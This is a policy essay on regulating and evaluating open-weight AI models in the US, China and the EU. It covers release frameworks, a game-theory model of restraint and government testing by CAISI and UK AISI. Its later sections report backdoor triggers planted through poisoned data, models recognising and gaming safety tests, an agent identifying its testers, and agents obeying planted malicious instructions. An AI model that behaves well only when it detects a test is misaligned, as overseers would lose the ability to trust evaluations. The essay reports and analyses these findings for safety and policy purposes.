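The October 2026 order to remove DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies does not make DeepSeek's next model harder to misuse, because DeepSeek can still post new weights and American companies can still download them. Data security is a good reason to remove DeepSeek's own app, but removing copies that run on government servers mainly reduces dependence on a Chinese supplier.

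### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, the developer of a new model has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties, but not from the duties on copyright and training material. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. Guidelines from the European Commission also exclude models that the developer charges for, and models whose licences limit use to research or exclude very large companies. Some models that the public calls open source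 would therefore not qualify.

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must test for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack, whether or not they publish the weights.

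The European computing threshold is a tenth of the Chinese and Californian ones. The Chinese models that used about 2 × 10^25 operations would be above the European threshold but below China's. A Chinese company could therefore have heavier duties in the EU than China's computing test would impose, although China's size or ranking tests might still cover its model.

The Act does not ban open-weight models above the threshold. A developer could publish one after assessing the risks and taking suitable precautions, but it is difficult to find precautions that still work after publication. To assess the risks honestly, the developer would have to consider what the model could do without filters, whereas the developer of a closed model could count on filters to reduce the risks somewhat.

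People who modify an open model can also become responsible for it. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rough test, whether the modification used at least a third as much computing as the original model. Someone can remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of that, so the test would usually miss the modifications that worry safety researchers, though it would identify a company that had almost built a new model.

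Of the three governments, the EU most clearly tries to reduce risk rather than gain a national advantage. Its rules apply equally to Mistral, OpenAI and Moonshot, and treat the most powerful open models much like closed ones. European companies may benefit indirectly because they publish fewer models above the threshold, but they would face the same requirements if they caught up.

### A framework for open-weight developers

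The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is more specific than most government rules about when a developer should hold back weights. It builds on a broader risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning signs. That earlier framework assumed that developers could control access to a model, so Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted it for models that anyone can copy.

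#### The four dimensions

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together.

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model. An assistant on a developer's server operates under known conditions. An open copy may end up in a bank, a hospital or a criminal's basement, and no one can be sure which filters it will have.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources similar to the original developer's. It also includes accidents and unexpected behaviour.
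- **Enabling capability:** what the model could help someone do. For an open model, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it after retraining.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can resist and recover from harm. Examples include fast software repairs, screening of DNA orders by the companies that make them, and public education about false information.

A release crosses the limit when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for combining them, so assessors must use their judgment. This lets them account for differences between hacking and biology, but two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

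Societal resilience is especially hard to judge for an open model because the release reaches many societies at once. Tse and colleagues recognise that the limit depends on the receiving society, so a careful developer would have to set its limit for one with fairly low resilience.

#### Why the limits are lower

Tse and colleagues set lower danger limits for open models than for closed ones because a closed model's developer can rely on filters, identity checks and account bans for part of its safety margin. Publishing the weights removes that part of the margin, lets more people attack the model, and gives them new ways to make it more capable.

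They would accept higher limits if open-source communities became better at finding and reducing threats. For example, defenders who have the weights can develop local protections more quickly. But the limits should be raised only once there is evidence that defenders are keeping up, since attackers get the weights on the same day.

#### Green, yellow and red

The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model with normal documentation and monitoring after release, but only if altered versions would also be acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and hosting sites should also take precautions. A red-zone model has crossed a red line, so the developer should suspend or postpone its release and reassess it.

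A developer's plan to publish a model's weights affects the yellow zone most. Filters and customer checks can manage a moderate risk for as long as a closed model is in service, but they work on an open model only until its weights are released. For an open model, yellow-zone restrictions therefore give the developer time to reduce the risk. If the developer reaches the end of a staged release without reducing it, publishing the weights would remove the restrictions while the risk remains.

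Tse and colleagues would also vary the amount of testing according to how an open model compares with the best closed ones. They recommend intensive testing and outside audits for an open model that is better than the best closed models, standard tests for one that matches them, and simpler tests for one that is well behind. This saves effort, but it could understate the danger when companies have restricted the best closed models. An open model that matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, would get only standard tests, but it should get the most demanding ones.

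The framework is voluntary, and developers who use it judge their own models. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in keeping the rules workable for companies that publish weights. Still, the authors recommend that developers give outside auditors full access before release and disclose how they monitor their models' reasoning. A product team with a launch date could ignore a bad result more easily than an outside auditor could.

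### Release decisions in 2026

Several Chinese developers restricted a release or weakened a model in the second half of the year. Ding and Anderson connect some of these decisions to the proposed export ban, but Z.ai began its staged release of GLM-5.3 about two months before Announcement No. 48, so it can't have been responding to that draft.

#### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. It first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. During this process, it also alerted organisations to flaws in their systems.

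Those warnings show how a staged release can reduce harm even if the final model is unchanged. An organisation that repairs a flaw before the model's release is safe from anyone who later uses GLM-5.3 to look for that flaw. The benefit depends on how many flaws the partners find and how quickly the owners repair them. A staged release does little against an attacker who uses the model to find a flaw the partners missed.

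Z.ai also had commercial reasons to sell API access before publishing the weights, since doing so gives a developer a period without competition from other hosts. The vetted security testing is better evidence of concern for safety, because it delayed the launch and was not needed to gain that period.

#### Alibaba's Qwen flagship

Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so it can still use all the controls of a closed service. This is the most effective of the Chinese companies' precautions against misuse by people with private copies.

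Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its best model is also the hardest to attribute to safety, because commercial and regulatory motives would lead to the same choice. Alibaba can earn more by selling access to the model than by letting competitors host it for free. Withholding the weights would also spare it a licence application, because the proposed controls don't cover API access. Alibaba could make a safety motive more credible by publishing the results of its danger tests and stating what would have to change before it released the weights.

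Customers who relied on open versions of Qwen can keep using older models, but those who want the latest flagship must now depend on Alibaba's servers.

#### Tencent and Moonshot

Tencent and Moonshot chose to reduce the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, and recent Chinese models have also become better at defence. If the changes last, this is a useful compromise, because a company in Jakarta could still download Hy4 to write software or check its own network, while an attacker would get less help.

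Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from training data offered a good balance of cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk. To find out how much Tencent and Moonshot reduced the risk, outside testers would have to retrain their models on hacking tasks and compare them with older open-weight models.

These changes also served the companies' commercial interests. A model with weak hacking abilities is less likely to fall under the export ban, and a developer that keeps publishing can keep attracting users around the world. But companies may reduce only the abilities measured by the ministries' chosen benchmark and leave other dangerous ones in place.

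Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards advanced hacking abilities as strategic assets that deserve tighter export controls. If he is right, Chinese companies may remove these abilities from the models they publish while stronger versions remain available to the state. Foreigners would then be safer from criminals who use downloaded models, but not from Chinese intelligence services.

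### How open each model should be

GLM-5.3 and the withheld Qwen model show that developers have options between full release and none. A developer can keep a model behind an API, give the weights to approved researchers, or let identified users download them. It can also publish a smaller or weaker model and keep the strongest version closed. Researchers who have the weights can study the model's inner workings, and if the developer vets these researchers carefully, the risk of a leak is much lower than with a public download. They could still copy the weights, so this option depends on trust and good security.

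*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed models. A model's openness would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and evidence of safety. Under this proposal, as under Tse and colleagues' recommendations, most models would remain open and only the more dangerous ones would be restricted. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework gives more detail on how to judge an open model, particularly the need to test altered versions.

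The Chinese export draft is also tiered, but mostly by size, rank and training data. Officials can check these more easily than how dangerous a model is, at least when a ranking is clear. Confirming a parameter count takes minutes, while properly testing whether a model can be turned into a hacking tool may take a skilled team weeks. Governments could use size or computing power to decide which models need testing, then base the release decision on the results. The EU's Act partly works this way. A small model with a specialised dangerous ability could still go untested, so developers would also need to report such abilities when they found them.

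Tiered release also needs someone who can refuse to move a model to the next tier. The developer has that power under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, and also in the United States unless officials find another legal power to intervene. China's proposed licensing would let officials veto some exports, but the promise of automatic licences suggests they would rarely veto open releases. Developers know their models best, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons to publish on time. The tiers would be much more than advice if an outside evaluator had full access to the model, enough weeks to attack it and the authority to delay publication.

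## Whether one country can restrain releases alone

An American evaluator with the necessary authority could delay a release by Meta but not one by China's Moonshot. Each government controls only its own developers, but models from either country can harm its hospitals and companies. A government that makes its developers hold back gives up users and influence, and may gain little safety if the other country publishes a similar model a few months later. Both governments might want fewer dangerous releases, but each would prefer the other to do most of the holding back.

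### When restraint pays

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the two interests combine. Two countries each have a new model of similar ability and choose whether to publish its weights. Publishing gives a country a benefit *b* in revenue, users and influence. The first release harms each country by *h*, and a second release harms each by a further *m*, its marginal risk. If only one country publishes, it scores *b* – *h* and its rival scores –*h*. If both publish, each scores *b* – *h* – *m*. If neither publishes, each scores 0.

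| Values | One publishes (publisher / rival) | Both publish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 4, *h* = 3, *m* = 3 | 1 / –3 | –2 each | Both publish, and both would have done better by holding back |
| *b* = 4, *h* = 3, *m* = 0.5 | 1 / –3 | 0.5 each | Both publish, and joint restraint would gain them nothing |
| *b* = 4, *h* = 5, *m* = 0.5 | –1 / –5 | –1.5 each | Each holds back if it expects the other to |

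When the second release does as much harm as the first (*m* = 3), a country does better by publishing, whether or not its rival does. It scores 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and –2 instead of –3 if the rival publishes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries publish and score –2 when they would each have scored 0 by holding back together. A promise to hold back would not be enough, because each side would gain by breaking it.

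If the second release adds little harm (*m* = 0.5), both countries still publish, but they end at 0.5. An agreement to hold back would leave them worse off. This is the expected result if new open-weight models add little to the harm done by old ones, and that harm is tolerable.

Raising *h* to 5 changes the choice, because a country that publishes alone now loses more than it gains. Each country would rather hold back if the other does too. But a country that holds back while its rival publishes ends at –5, so with these numbers it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 78 percent likely to do the same.

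In all three cases *b* is larger than *m*, so a country whose rival has already published is better off publishing too. Holding back alone would be the better choice only if the second release caused more damage at home than the country gained from it. That could happen if the second model had a dangerous ability that the first one lacked.

Research on AI competition uses the same games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, treats races to build stronger AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt", in which each side cooperates if it trusts the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a problem of trust, because a country that lost control of its own system would suffer along with everyone else. This argument applies only partly to open weights. A country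 that publishes a good hacking tool will probably survive and may profit, so it is less obvious that *h* exceeds *b*.

### What the game leaves out

If a supplier outside the two countries, such as Mistral, published a comparable model, both countries would suffer *h* whatever they did. With *h* at 5, each would score –5 if both held back, and either could raise its score by 3.5 by publishing. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore need that supplier to join or to be well behind.

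The harms may also be unequal. Suppose *h* is 5 for the United States and 3 for China, with *m* at 0.5. China would publish whatever the United States did, and the United States would publish in reply, leaving the United States at –1.5 and China at 0.5. China may well see the harm as smaller. Graham Webster, in Tech Policy Press, points out that China already considered itself very vulnerable to sabotage and espionage, so better AI for attackers changes a problem it already had.

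Repeated play makes restraint easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that breaks a mutual understanding gains 1 in that round, then loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by publishing. Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart, which gives a rival frequent chances to respond. But neither country can undo the harm by returning to restraint, because copies of the released models remain.

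The largest omission is the benefit to defenders. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. In his illustrative baseline, skilled attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. After a year, the chance of having one is about 61 percent for the skilled attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. Publishing at the start would therefore help defenders slightly more than skilled attackers, but it would help casual attackers most, because they would not have looked for a substitute.

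Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the model with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them. Giving selected defenders a head start before publication was best in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent, and publishing with few restrictions in the rest. When he widened the range of assumptions, keeping the model closed almost tied with publishing it with safeguards. He warns that these shares are not probabilities, and nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take.

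His analysis is most useful when a rival state already has an equivalent model. If Chinese intelligence services have one, withholding the weights of an American model does not weaken them, and it may leave American defenders with worse tools. Withholding then makes sense only if it prevents enough harm by others, such as criminals.

### Keeping foreign weights out

A government can quickly cut off a closed model. Wang and Gewirtz write in *State control* that Washington did this with Fable 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic then disabled the model for Americans too. To stop Americans from using Kimi K3, an open-weight model, officials would have to find every copy.

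The AI reporter Tony Peng makes the usual objection to a US ban on open-weight models. Published weights spread around the world in minutes, he says, so a ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad still downloaded the model. MacCarthy (2026) quotes Peng in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* but disagrees. He argues that people have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. He would ban only models that failed a safety assessment, and he compares the ban to gun laws, which he thinks reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns.

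He is more persuasive about large models than small ones. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is much harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company. Someone can run a small model on their own computer, so they need a host only for the download.

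Cloud companies can easily stop offering a banned model, but it is harder for them to find a renamed copy that a customer has loaded onto rented machines unless they inspect private files. Hosting sites also have trouble finding renamed copies, though they can compare the weights with those of the banned model.

Moonshot offered K3 as an online service for eleven days before it published the weights. A government with a testing team ready could use such a gap to assess the model and have American hosts refuse the weights from the first day, but it could not stop Alibaba's ModelScope or a site in a third country from hosting them.

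Derivative models make a ban harder to define. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban would apply to a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A strict ban would remove the many American models adapted from Chinese ones, but people could evade a looser one with a little retraining.

In 2025, the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). No company can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so large hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models.

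The companies that would have to enforce any restriction mostly oppose one. Amazon and Google joined a letter in 2026 asking the government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, Just Security reports, and Microsoft signed another defending open weights. These companies could also lose customers. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

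MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach hosts and users abroad, so he proposes cooperating with China. He would strengthen the American position by making access to the US market depend on passing safety tests, and he criticises the administration for apparently exempting open-weight models from its voluntary review. Controlling market access would give Washington some influence even over companies that give their weights away. Webster notes that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models. Losing American hosts would therefore cost them money.

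### Slowing the next model

Washington has more power over models that Chinese companies have not yet trained. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

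Unnamed people familiar with the companies told Reuters that the pressure was already having an effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the account carried by The Business Times, reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American laboratories had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

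Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would hurt developers sooner, because they use other models' answers to refine updates. Limits on computing, he said, would hurt the large training runs behind new flagship models. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects the effect to vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

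These controls are the most effective restraint one country can impose on the other, but they are poorly targeted for safety. They slow a harmless translation model as much as a hacking tool, and they can't stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. They may also encourage smaller models. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model of 750 billion parameters, and claimed that it matched models of 2 to 3 trillion. If Chinese developers respond to a chip shortage by making smaller models more capable, and then publish them, more attackers will be able to afford to run them.

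### Whether users switch suppliers

Withholding models does less good if users switch to another country's, as Hedlin expects them to if American companies stop publishing. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* considers the reverse case and urges the United States to spread its technology more widely if China restricts its own, which would mean treating China's restraint as a chance to win customers.

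There is good evidence that developers switch models when a better or cheaper one appears. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that the use of open and closed models in one online marketplace changed with their relative prices and abilities. Switching is probably easier in a marketplace that offers many models side by side than for a bank that has built its software around one of them. The rapid shift towards building on Chinese models also shows that developers can change models quickly.

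Neither case shows what happens when a supplier withdraws. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. That is a closer example, but it is a single case and happened in an emergency. Alibaba provided a better test earlier in 2026, when it kept its strongest Qwen3.6 model behind an API before returning to publishing top models with Qwen3.8. Researchers could check whether downloads of competing models rose during that period.

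Attackers may find some suppliers hard to replace. Commey reports UK AISI's estimates of the cost of running models through a long simulated hacking exercise at their advertised prices. The estimates were about $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who had to replace DeepSeek with GLM-5.2 would pay nearly 40 times as much. So if DeepSeek stopped publishing models, attackers might lose more than the number of suppliers suggests, although they could keep using the versions they had.

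The loss would also affect ordinary developers. The Atlantic Council notes that nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey cited by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products.

### The encryption precedent

Opponents of restrictions often cite the American attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s. The government limited exports, so software companies sold weaker versions abroad, while programmers in other countries wrote their own strong encryption. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000. The Atlantic Council treats this as an example of officials rushing to prohibit a technology because some people misuse it, and notes that the effort never led to an outright ban.

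As when Gomes uses it, the comparison with encryption fits weights that are already public better than models that few organisations could train. Tencent and Moonshot have repeated part of encryption's history by reducing their models' hacking abilities before release. But unlike encryption software, the largest models do not run on an ordinary computer.

AI models also become outdated faster than encryption software. A good encryption program can stay useful for decades, so one leaked copy can permanently defeat a policy of restricting it. An AI model falls behind within about a year, so a government that prevents the next release achieves something even if every earlier model is still in circulation, provided that defences improve faster than attackers get better at using the old models.

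The encryption limits were meant to keep American technology from going abroad, so they are better evidence about China's draft export controls than about a ban on Qwen, which would keep foreign technology out. They suggest that export controls fail once foreigners can make something equally good, and American companies can already make models as good as China's.

### Restraint without an agreement

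Beijing may limit releases without any deal. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, says that as open-weight models approach the risks of Anthropic's Mythos, "China may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, especially in open form (Shen (2026), in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). The Jamestown Foundation expects tiered rules under which companies would publish basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones for security review and keep the most sensitive in China.

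By the autumn of 2026 Alibaba and Anthropic were each withholding a leading model, without any negotiated agreement. If such restraint continued, Washington would get part of what it wants, because foreign developers would have fewer free Chinese models to depend on and criminals would have fewer new ones to run privately. But Chinese agencies could still use the withheld models, and copies of older models would remain in circulation. China's draft controls also would not restrict API access and would license open releases automatically, so they might not prevent many weights from being released.

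China would keep up this kind of restraint only as long as it suited Beijing. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the draft export controls let China slow or stop its AI exports whenever it chooses. In the game, China would be most likely to keep holding back if the United States did too. But Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to MacCarthy. If American companies won over Qwen's users with models like that, Chinese officials would have a good reason to let Alibaba publish again.

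Chinese restraint might also come late. Webster reports that Chinese experts expect American laboratories to run into extraordinary dangers first, since the best Chinese models are roughly six months behind. Officials may therefore believe they can keep allowing releases until something goes wrong in the United States. Webster adds that they could then require particular safeguards instead of stopping publication.

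American officials may not match Chinese restraint. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow its own progress, and nobody had a clear answer. Officials who always want a larger lead would use Chinese restraint to extend it. Chinese officials who expected that would have less reason to hold back.

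So Chinese limits could plausibly achieve what Washington wants for some new flagship models, but relying on them is a weak long-term plan. The best evidence would be how China runs its licensing system. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says the key question is whether the controls will be little more than extra paperwork or a real means of controlling open-source AI. Real control would be evident if the commerce ministry refused or long delayed a leading open release because of what the model could do, while the licences would be mere paperwork if it approved every release for a year, including models that did well on hacking tests.

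The motives behind decisions about the next flagship models will be harder to judge. If Kimi K4 is late, Moonshot may be short of chips. If Moonshot finishes K4, sells access to it for months and never publishes the weights, it is clearly choosing to withhold them, though perhaps to earn more money. The best sign of a safety motive would be a published test result that explained the decision, followed by a release once the company had fixed the problem. If Chinese companies kept their most dangerous models closed even after an American company had published the weights of a comparable one, China would be showing restraint that did not depend on the United States.

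## Whether rivals can test each other's models

Each government could rely more on the other's restraint if it could check the other's models for itself. Loke and Casper argued in The Wire China that published weights allow this without "blind trust or specialized infrastructure" between the two countries. American officials have tested several Chinese models this way and reproduced some of the developers' own scores, but a rival can't learn everything it would want to know from a model's weights.

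### What a tester can do with the weights

A tester starts by downloading the weights and running them on machines the developer doesn't control. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI took the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai, so the company couldn't see the questions or substitute a better-behaved model.

The tester then has to run the model properly, because wrong settings can make a good model look poor. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended and reproduced two of the company's published scores. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths problems, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A hostile tester could have left out the prompt and truthfully published the lower scores.

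Once the model works, the tester can run any test as often as it likes, and the developer can't limit the requests or close the account. The tester can also retrain the model to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI used only prompts to try to get round GLM-5.2's built-in refusals and didn't retrain the model to remove them, so its results are a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it.

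A tester who has the weights can also examine the model's inner workings, as outside researchers do. This can show which parts matter for a particular behaviour, but researchers can't simply read a model's aims from its weights.

Finally, other people can repeat the test on an identical file. ExploitBench, for example, is a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. A laboratory in Shanghai could run GLM-5.2 through it and see whether the model also scores about 21 percent. The laboratory couldn't repeat PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in a different programming language, because CAISI keeps those tasks private. This stops developers from training on them, but it also means Z.ai has to trust CAISI's score.

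Loke and Casper are too optimistic about infrastructure. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. A Chinese government laboratory would need comparable computing power to test a large American model thoroughly, and export controls make the best chips hard to get.

### What the weights do not show

A model's weights don't include a list of the documents used to train it. Testers can sometimes get a model to recite passages it has memorised, and they can guess at the rest from its strengths and weaknesses. For example, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking scores support the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable, because Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of the copied answers. But the scores would look the same if Moonshot had simply trained K3 less on hacking.

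Hidden triggers are harder still to find. A ten-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^47 possible forms, so nobody can try them all. Even the developer may not know the trigger exists. According to UK AISI, the British government's testing body, research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that outsiders can plant such triggers more easily than experts had believed, by adding bad examples to training data.

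Testers also can't use published weights to assess the versions a company has kept private. Alibaba's withheld Qwen flagship may be much better at hacking than any Qwen model that CAISI can download. An accurate test of the public version could therefore mislead American officials about China's AI capabilities.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Neo Research, a safety testing laboratory in Singapore, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai an Anthropic-designed test that places a model in a fictional scenario threatening its goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising such tests to nearly matching American ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80 percent for test recognition. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in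 its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but its good behaviour is less reassuring. Some systems can also work out who is testing them. When UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model with that ability could in principle behave well only for CAISI.

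Access to the weights helps a little, because a tester can change the scenario thousands of times and look for internal signs that the model is holding back. But detecting this reliably is still a research problem, and it affects American models at least as much as Chinese ones.

### CAISI's results

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. It reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December and on DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026 (CAISI, 2026). In July it published two more reports, one on GLM-5.2 and one, jointly with the British, on Kimi K3.

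| Chinese model | American models compared | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20 percent more hacking and software tasks. Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | It scored 40 percent on one hacking test, against 74, 47 and 50. It beat all three on one maths test, with 93 percent |
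| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | It was about eight months behind overall, and scored 44 percent on PortBench against 78, 41 and 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | It matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, overall. It scored 21 percent on ExploitBench against 57, 38 and 41 |

CAISI calculates an overall lag with a method that psychologists use to score exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ – θ)). It finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

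The result depends partly on which tests are used and how they are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, maths and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on every maths test but trailed it by 33 points on abstract reasoning and 39 on hacking. A tester who gave maths more weight would have reported a smaller gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the two countries widening, with an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying roughly the same.

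### The charge of politicised testing

The US government has given Chinese developers reasons to distrust these tests. In CAISI's announcement of its DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the word "adversary". CAISI is also instructed to study international competition in AI as well as security, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts China's access to chips and computing power. The Decoder says CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

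Some Chinese commentators take the same view of American security research in general. The magazine 文化纵横 translated a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and told readers that its "security threats" ultimately served to lobby the US government to suppress China. The think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release. Three days may be enough to run standard tests, but hardly enough to retrain the model or look for hidden triggers. CAISI took about three weeks to report on GLM-5.2.

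CAISI's choice of comparisons can also favour American products, even when it has a good reason. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the usual filters on for American closed models and added none to GLM-5.2. This reflects what a criminal gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but not what a customer of Z.ai's own service gets if Z.ai runs filters there.

CAISI has a strong defence of the figures themselves. It chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It has also published findings favourable to Chinese companies. V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, which also refused most openly malicious hacking questions. Lutnick's phrase "adversary AI" does not appear in CAISI's later accounts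 of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

The figures therefore deserve more trust than the politicians' descriptions of them. A bigger problem is that American officials may not accept a good result. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly concluded that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true of every country's models. If officials apply it only to Chinese ones, they can hold a bad result on an American test against a Chinese developer without ever fully accepting a good one.

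### When testers compare results

CAISI has matched Chinese developers' results on some tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2. Results may match less well on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software. CAISI says its scores there tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and computing budgets. DeepSeek and CAISI also reached different conclusions about V4 Pro because they chose different tests. DeepSeek's tests put it level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

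Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI scored it only about four points behind the older Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 18 points behind on the private PortBench. GLM-5.2's training data may have included answers to the public test, or PortBench may measure a skill that Z.ai neglected. Z.ai can't find out which without seeing PortBench's tasks.

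The British results are a partial check on the American ones. UK AISI estimated that the best open models lag four to seven months behind in hacking, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together.

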